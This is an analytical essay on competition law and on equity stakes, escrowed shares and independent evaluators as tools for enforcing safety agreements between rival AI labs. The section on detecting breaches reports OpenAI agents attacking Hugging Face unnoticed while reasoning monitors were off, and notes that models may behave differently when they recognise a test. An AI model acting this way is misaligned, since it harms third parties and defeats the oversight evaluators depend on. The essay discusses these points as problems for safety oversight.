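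Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the CMA's decision a sign that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. TechRadar notes that the decision came one day after the formal inquiry began, but the CMA had by then been gathering evidence for fifteen months. The CMA's reasoning is consistent with its own test, though the test leaves a lot of room for judgement because no clear line separates a high degree of influence from control.

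The CMA did not decide in any of the three cases whether the partnership harmed competition, and it could reach a different result on new facts. Britain raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would exceed that if 0.2% of its revenue came from Britain. The CMA's reason for closing the Amazon inquiry therefore very probably no longer applies. The CMA would still need a new deal or an increase in Amazon's influence to open another inquiry.

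### The proposal to make Google sell

In August 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. According to Verdict, the remedies the Justice Department proposed that November could have forced Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. The department worried that Google might control the AI companies most likely to take users away from its search engine.

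Anthropic objected in February 2025 that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop products and "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier" (quoted in Mintz, 2025). On this argument, the sale would strengthen Anthropic's much larger rivals and cause the harm to competition that the government wanted to prevent. Anthropic also told the judge that OpenAI and Microsoft would gain a strategic advantage, according to GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*.

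This argument is self-interested but partly right. In a forced sale, another investor would have bought Google's shares, and Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already invested. But a buyer who knew that Google had to sell could have demanded a low price, and that price would have affected Anthropic's next funding round. If it had reduced the value of new shares by 10%, Anthropic would have had to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. Anthropic might also have lost Google as a source of future funding. The argument does not address the concern that Google competes less hard with a company it partly owns.

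On 7 March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments, saying that evidence gathered since November had shown a risk of unintended consequences. The department and 38 state attorneys general still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, as Godoy (2025) reports in *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case*. The department now asked only that Google notify the authorities before making new AI investments. This would have let them object to a new investment but would not have affected Google's existing stake.

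In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google sell Chrome. He barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Chrome, Gemini and its search engine, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its stake in Anthropic.

### What the FTC learned about the partnerships

The FTC studied all three partnerships using its power to demand company documents. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025. The report omits many names and details to protect confidential information, so it is often unclear which partnership had which terms.

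Executives of at least one cloud company could advise the lab the company had invested in, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards at the same time for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's board in March 2023.

Several agreements limited what the labs could offer to other companies. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud. Such a term protects the cloud company's sales, but it could delay a lab that is ready to launch.

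The cloud companies also learned a lot about the labs. Depending on the partnership, they had access to models, development methods, plans for new chips, financial forecasts and data on customers' usage. The companies could place engineers in each other's offices. One cloud company wrote that working with its partner would help it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining AI models. Another company in the study described the risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research.

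FTC staff feared three kinds of harm. First, cloud companies might keep scarce chips for themselves and their partners, leaving other developers without enough. One cloud company had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed computing power for short periods. Second, purchase commitments and software written for particular chips might make it too expensive for the labs to leave their cloud partners. OpenAI seems to have still been moving its work to Azure 17 months after agreeing to. Third, the cloud companies might use what they learned about the labs to build competing products.

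These were possibilities to watch, not findings that anyone had broken the law. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the staff's description of the partnerships but objected to their discussion of possible harms. He thought a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that discussion or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days after the statement, did agree that the FTC should stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

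His criticism of the predictions about chips and talent is fair, because supporting them would require evidence from other developers and cloud companies. His criticism is weaker on the flow of information, because the staff had documents showing that sensitive information reached the cloud companies, although the staff did not establish that a cloud company had misused it.

### Why passivity conflicts with safety

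An investor lowers its legal risk by having no votes, no board seats and little confidential information about the lab. But this also leaves it with little power to act if the lab neglects safety. The table shows why competition authorities worry about the rights that would give it more power.

| Investor's right | Use for safety | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Replace directors who ignore a danger | Choose directors who avoid competing with the investor |
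| Board seat | Question a release and vote against it | Pass the lab's plans to the investor |
| Observer seat or regular briefings | Learn of a problem before release | Learn what the lab will launch, and when |
| Veto over releases | Stop a dangerous model | Stop a model that threatens the investor's own |

A veto is the most useful of these rights for safety, but also the hardest to trust a competitor with. If Google could block a new Claude model, its stake would discourage it from doing so only when the delay cost Anthropic more than about seven times what Gemini gained. Google could say it was acting for safety whatever its motive, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

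Investors with shares in several competing companies can also be suspected of organising a cartel. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to press for lower production in the name of climate goals. The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states' legal arguments in May 2025, and in August a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. An investor that urged several labs to train fewer large models could face a similar lawsuit.

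The authorities' concern about leaks is also reasonable, because safety information is often commercially valuable. An investor who reads a report that an unreleased model can find serious software vulnerabilities learns of a danger, but also learns how capable the model is and what the lab may soon sell.

An investor could avoid much of this problem by asking for less information. Its contract could require an independent evaluator to test each model and tell the investor only whether the lab had followed its own safety policy. The evaluator would see the confidential details, and the investor would not need a director or a veto. The CMA might still count this right as a source of influence, but it would give the investor far less control over the lab's commercial policy than the power to block a release. But without a veto, the investor could respond to a bad result only by complaining,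 withholding future money or using any rights under its other contracts.

### What rivals may agree about safety without owning shares

Labs can cooperate on safety without owning any part of each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, applies when competitors make an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. It does not prevent a lab from publishing its safety research or deciding on its own to delay a model.

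Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. If two labs promised each other not to release a model for six months, the government could call that a restriction of output. The labs would want a court to consider the safety benefits, but a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes this difficult. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Labs that agreed to pause because they thought racing was dangerous would be making much the same claim.

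Joint work on safety can also hide an agreement not to compete. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers, accusing them of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay the technology, so that none would have to install it before the others. The companies settled. A similar agreement between labs might delay safety tools as easily as dangerous models.

Labs have much more freedom to agree on how to test models. Product standards can be lawful if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps companies from biasing them in their own favor. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of an electrical code. Labs would run a similar risk if they wrote a test that only the largest labs could afford to pass. A common test is safer legally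 if each lab can decide for itself what to do with the results.

The same distinction applies to exchanging information. Labs can usually defend telling each other about a method for bypassing safeguards, a flaw in a widely used test or a group of criminals misusing their models. Swapping launch dates, prices or plans for computing capacity would be much harder to defend. Some information falls in between. A lab that tells a competitor its next model failed a test may be giving an important warning, but it also reveals that the launch will probably be late. Sending such a warning through an independent body that removes names and dates would reduce the risk.

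American labs lost some official guidance on these questions in December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A lab can still describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Getting an answer takes time, and the answer does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

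Congress has given some kinds of cooperation more protection, though not specifically for AI safety:

- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. This would cover some attacks on or by AI systems, but not most other safety research. Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025.
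- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. It also limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government of their project. It does not make an unlawful agreement lawful.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. The government could try to use it for AI safety, but labs could not invoke it on their own.

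The first two laws would do little to help a private promise to slow down, and the third would help only if the government were involved. Labs may, however, jointly ask legislators to require a pause or testing, because US antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even by competitors. If a law then required every lab to wait, the labs would not need an agreement with each other.

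## Whether equity ties between rival labs could support safety cooperation

Labs can lawfully share test methods and warnings without owning any part of each other. It is harder for one lab to rely on another's promise to give up an advantage, such as an early start on a profitable model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards, and that its pause in September weakened its competitive position. The paper proposes thresholds that all labs would share.

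Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, shared thresholds and honest reporting are not enough, because a lab could see that its rivals were being careful and race anyway. An equity stake that serves as a hostage could help in that case. But if the labs would all slow down once they could check on each other, inspection would solve most of the problem and a hostage would add little.

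### Who has proposed equity ties

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines an AI company, Magma, that expects to develop transformative AI within a year. He suggests Magma could reduce the pressure to race by making deals with its competitors, from sharing information to merging. He briefly mentions other labs holding equity in Magma as one incentive, but does not suggest the size or terms of the stakes.

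Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab, because coming second in a race for military supremacy could mean annihilation. Both governments would then benefit from the same lab's success.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for equity ties between competing labs. The first three designs in the table therefore apply the theory of hostages to AI labs. The fourth is a promise OpenAI made in 2018.

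| Design | What the labs pledge | Who judges a breach | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share swap | The value of their shares in each other | Nobody | The shares lose value if the breach harms the rival | Small stakes deter little |
| Shares in escrow | Shares they will forfeit | An independent evaluator | The escrow agent hands over the shares | Some breaches are hidden or extremely profitable |
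| Common investor with safety rights | Future funding or cheap shares | The investor or an evaluator | The investor withholds money or buys at a discount | Rich labs can do without the investor |
| Promise to join a rival that is ahead | Their own place in the race | The lab that made the promise | It stops competing and helps the rival | Breaking the promise carries no set penalty |

### A share swap

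In a share swap, each lab gives the other some of its own shares, creating a cross-holding. Suppose two labs, each worth $1.4 trillion, exchange shares worth $60 billion, or 4.3% of each company. One lab then breaks a safety agreement, which earns it $30 billion and costs the other $100 billion. The lab that broke the agreement loses about $4.3 billion on its shares in the other lab but still comes out almost $26 billion ahead. A swap of this size deters a breach only if it costs the rival more than 23 times what the lab breaking the agreement gains.

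A breach that mainly endangers the public, such as skipping a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, may not affect the rival's share price, in which case the swap imposes no penalty.

A larger swap would make each lab care more about the other's success, as the race models suggest, but the labs might struggle to agree on a price. Suppose the winner of the race will be worth $2 trillion, the loser nothing, and each lab thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then values itself at $1.4 trillion and its rival at $600 billion. If they swap 4.3% stakes, each believes it is giving up $60 billion of shares to receive about $26 billion. Karnofsky thought deals between labs might become easier once one lab was clearly likely to lead, because labs had very different views of which of them would matter most. By then, however, the leader may see little reason to give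 away part of its lead.

The labs would also have to decide whether the shares carried voting rights. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to issue shares with the right to vote for directors. Non-voting shares would reduce the risk of a dispute over control like the one between Volkswagen and Suzuki. But a lab with non-voting shares could do little as a shareholder if it thought the other lab was becoming careless.

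### Shares in escrow

Labs could avoid most of the swap's problems by pledging shares that they lose only if they break a specific promise. Each lab would issue shares to an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds assets until agreed conditions are met. The shares would carry no votes while the agent held them. An independent evaluator would decide whether a lab had broken the agreement. If it had, the agent would hand over that lab's shares. Otherwise, the agent would return them when the agreement ended.

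Raub's basic model assumes that a breach always costs a party its hostage, but detection is less certain for AI labs. If G is the gain, q the chance that the evaluator catches the breach and H the value of the pledge, the lab expects to lose qH by breaking the agreement. The pledge deters it when:

H > G/q

A lab that would gain $30 billion and has a 50% chance of being caught must pledge slightly more than $60 billion, about 4.3% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, for its expected loss to exceed its gain.

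| Gain from the breach | 90% chance of detection | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $33 billion (2.4% of the company) | $60 billion (4.3%) | $300 billion (21%) |
| $140 billion | $156 billion (11%) | $280 billion (20%) | $1.4 trillion (100%) |
| $700 billion | $778 billion (56%) | $1.4 trillion (100%) | More than the company is worth |

The table assumes that a lab keeps its gain even if the evaluator catches the breach. If the evaluator can act early enough to cancel the gain, for instance by having the lab delete a model before release, a breach worth $30 billion with a 50% chance of detection requires a pledge of only $30 billion. Fast inspections could therefore halve the pledge even if they don't make detection more likely.

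Wrong decisions increase the amount a lab must pledge. Suppose the evaluator would wrongly find an honest lab in breach 2% of the time. Breaking the agreement then raises the chance of losing the shares by only 48 percentage points, so the lab must pledge $62.5 billion in shares. An honest lab would expect to lose $1.25 billion through mistakes, which is a reason to define breaches narrowly and allow a quick appeal.

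### Which shares, and who receives them?

A lab could pledge its own shares or its shares in a rival, and the choice matters most when a breach decides who wins the race. Suppose the lab pledges $60 billion of its rival's shares, and the breach lets it win and halves the rival's value. The shares are worth $30 billion by the time the agent hands them over. With a 50% chance of detection, the lab's expected loss from forfeiture is $15 billion, half of what it gains from the breach.

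The lab also loses $30 billion from the fall in the rival's share price, whether or not the evaluator catches the breach. Its total expected loss is therefore $45 billion, which appears enough to deter a breach that would earn it $30 billion. But the lab could offset much of its loss on the shares by shorting the rival's stock beforehand, and winning would probably earn it much more than $30 billion. If the rival was worth $1.4 trillion and lost half its value, a winner that captured just a tenth of that loss would gain $70 billion.

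The lab's own shares are a better pledge than its shares in the rival because they are likely to rise if the breach succeeds. They also compensate the rival better, since it receives part of the company that beat it. If the rival gets back its own shares after they have lost half their value, its other owners gain $30 billion, which offsets little of a $700 billion loss.

But paying the rival creates problems. A lab that stands to receive $60 billion has a reason to accuse its competitor falsely, as Williamson warned about cash hostages. If both labs break the agreement and the evaluator catches both, their payments cancel out and neither is worse off. The rival could also sell the shares it receives and spend the money on racing.

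Sending forfeited shares to an independent fund for safety research would avoid these problems. The labs would then need to care more about preventing breaches than about being compensated for them. That seems reasonable for a safety agreement, because money paid to a rival lab would not compensate the public for the added danger.

### A common investor with safety rights

An investor with shares in several labs could refuse to fund any lab that broke shared safety rules, though this threat is weak against labs that can easily raise money elsewhere. The investor could instead receive a right to buy a lab's shares at a discount after a breach. If the investor can pay $60 billion for shares worth $120 billion, the lab's other owners lose $60 billion, as they would with the escrow. But the investor gains that $60 billion only if a breach is found, so it should not decide whether a breach occurred.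 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes investors from that role by requiring that an evaluator hold no equity in the lab it assesses.

Microsoft already owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also sells computing power and trains its own models. The OpenAI Foundation has a better motive for supporting safety cooperation because its duty is to OpenAI's mission. Its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. If the foundation exchanged a tenth of that stake for Anthropic shares at the offer price, it would own about 1.8% of Anthropic.

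Holding shares in a rival lab would give the OpenAI Foundation some financial interest in both labs but real power only at OpenAI, where it appoints the directors. It could more usefully place some of its OpenAI shares in escrow, to be forfeited if OpenAI's managers broke a safety agreement between the labs. The Foundation has the power to replace those managers, and it would then lose shares if they broke the agreement. However, its assets are charitable, so a forfeiture would cost the charity's beneficiaries money unless the recipient served the same purpose.

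### A promise to join a rival that is ahead

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise addresses the race more directly than a shareholding does. If the second-placed lab joins the leader, the leader can spend more time on safety without worrying that the other will overtake it. But OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival was close enough or safe enough, and it did not pledge anything that it would forfeit if it refused to step aside. If two labs each believed they were ahead, each would also expect the other to step aside.

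It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a newer list of OpenAI's operating principles, leaves the promise out. It says instead that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

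OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, though. In its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, it committed to publishing the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles its for-profit company will use. The group Not For Private Gain counted the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. In September 2026, the group asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and explain how it would keep it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered.

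The agreement's clearest obligation is to publish the Charter. The attorney general could take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court, but a rival lab is not a party to it and could not demand help. The agreement does remove one possible excuse for refusing, because it requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. They could therefore stop competing with a rival for safety reasons even if shareholders lost money.

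Equity could give a lab more reason to keep such a promise. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of winning, its rival has an 80% chance, and racing creates a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The weaker lab can expect 16% of the prize and the leader 64%. If the weaker lab joins the leader and this lowers the risk of disaster to 5%, together they can expect 95%. Both are better off if the weaker lab receives between about 17% and 32% of the combined project.

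This is close to Karnofsky's idea of other labs holding equity in the leader. The weaker lab would need to secure its shares before it stopped training models, because the leader could demand better terms afterwards. Competition authorities would also probably treat such a close combination of two leading labs as a merger.

### Can anyone detect a breach?

An evaluator may struggle to establish a breach, because sometimes even the lab does not know what its models are doing. Not For Private Gain recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

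Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

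The labs could make breaches easier to detect by promising specific actions instead of safe outcomes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's stated safety claims and report publicly. A lab might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every model its staff use internally. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check this much more easily than a claim that a model was safe overall.

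Evaluators could also check for a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Altman has said that OpenAI now writes one before training runs that it expects to improve a model's capabilities substantially, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. An evaluator could easily see whether a safety case was missing, but would find it harder to judge whether one was good enough. Labs may also learn to satisfy the rules while neglecting dangers that the rules do not cover, so an escrow would work best alongside evaluators who can report any danger they find.

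### If a catastrophe destroys the shares too

A lab may not care about forfeiting its shares if it expects a disaster to make them worthless anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, similarly argues that Anthropic's stocks and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

This is a serious objection to a share swap, because the shares can lose value too late to deter anyone. It applies less to an escrow that penalises unsafe conduct before a disaster happens. For example, a lab could lose $60 billion for starting a training run without the required monitoring, whether or not the run goes wrong.

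The penalty therefore has to come quickly. Volkswagen and Suzuki's arbitration took almost four years, and an AI race could be over in that time. An escrow agreement could require the evaluator to decide within 30 days and the escrow agent to transfer the shares immediately. Any appeal would come afterwards.

Speed would not help if a lab's leaders expected the breach to give them control over the world's most powerful technology. They might not care about money, or might expect to make so much that no pledge could deter them. In the escrow table, a $700 billion gain with an even chance of detection requires a pledge equal to the entire company. A pledge is therefore much better suited to deterring ordinary commercial breaches than a breach by a lab that expects it is about to win the race outright.

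### Labs outside the agreement

Two labs that delay a model by three months for testing keep their lead only if their nearest competitor is more than three months behind. A competitor one month behind would end up two months ahead, with whatever precautions it chose. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers particularly fear losing ground to China, where developers of models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

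The labs could agree to suspend the delay if a developer outside the agreement came too close to catching up. A lab that wanted to race would then have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress, so the independent evaluator should measure it. But even if the measurement were accurate, the suspension would release the labs from their promise when competition was most intense, and would not make the outsider any safer.

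The objection is weaker against precautions that take little time. Requiring monitoring on every internal test might delay a lab by days, while a ban on training larger models might delay it by a year. In September 2026, Altman distinguished pacing from stopping and thought labs should do what they could themselves. He thought governments' help was most clearly needed for international coordination. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

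### A safety agreement or a cartel?

Labs that promise not to outpace each other may also find it easier to keep prices high. But AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that faster progress may be harmful when a technology could threaten humanity's survival. On this view, merging competitors can be good because it leaves fewer of them racing.

The case for safety cooperation supports limits on dangerous development, but not higher prices for an existing chatbot. A share swap affects both development and prices, because it gives each lab a share of the other's profits from all its products. If each lab instead puts its own shares in escrow, neither gains a claim on the other's ordinary profits. A lab can still cut prices or win all its rival's customers without losing the shares it pledged, as long as it keeps its safety promises.

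The escrow is therefore less harmful to competition than the swap, though the agreement behind it could still be unlawful. Limiting the promises to testing, monitoring and security would reduce the legal risk, but it would also provide less safety because it would exclude promises to delay, which labs are most tempted to break.

### What labs have achieved without owning shares

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that the o3 reasoning model behaved well in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more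 mistakes.

The exercise showed that competitors could find weaknesses in each other's models and publish them. An equity stake held as a hostage would have added little, because both labs were sharing models they already sold and either could stop at any time. Cooperation also survived a commercial dispute. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* recounts that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models that August because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5.

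Testing unreleased models would require more trust because the tester might copy what it learned. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020) explain in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* how a company can win a partner's trust by limiting its own ability to exploit shared knowledge. Suppose joint testing is worth $100 million and costs each lab $10 million. If the stronger lab could leave with knowledge worth $90 million and the weaker lab with nothing, an equal split of the remaining $10 million would give the weaker lab only $5 million. That is less than its cost, so it would refuse to take part. If the stronger lab kept its testers apart from its model builders and could leave with only $20 million worth of knowledge, the weaker lab could expect $40 million.

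Arora and colleagues conclude that contracts and equity ties fully solve this problem only under strict conditions. For labs, separating the two teams would probably be cheaper than exchanging shares and would protect secrets more directly.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a bolder rule, requiring any lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs. This would reduce the gain from racing ahead in secret instead of raising the penalty for it. Halving that gain would also halve the pledge needed in an escrow. But the rule would spread dangerous capabilities more widely, and labs would still need inspectors because a lab could hide a model.

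The Frontier Model Forum has supported more regular cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published guidance on safety practices and helped set up a fund for safety research. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

A lab usually gives up little by sharing a warning about criminals, and it may receive a useful warning in return. Raub explains that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without a hostage, because each party can later punish the other for cheating and tell third parties what happened. Cooperation may still fail when one party has a "golden opportunity", a chance to gain so much by cheating that later punishment hardly matters. The Forum has given labs a reason to exchange routine warnings, but a lab that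 was close to winning the race might not care about losing future warnings.

The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026 go further, because they look inside the companies. After Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By 15 October, Anthropic had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

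Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which is also paying for its evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. The article also points out that the labs still largely control what outsiders can examine and publish.

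On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI has presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, in which several companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

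Pledging shares as a hostage could have helped here, because the promise was specific and the evaluators would know whether OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI could have placed shares in escrow and agreed to forfeit them unless evaluators confirmed by a certain date that they had the promised access. If withholding full access were worth $500 million to OpenAI, and the evaluators had a 90% chance of reporting it, a pledge of about $560 million would be enough to remove the incentive. That is 0.04% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would need to own shares in the other.
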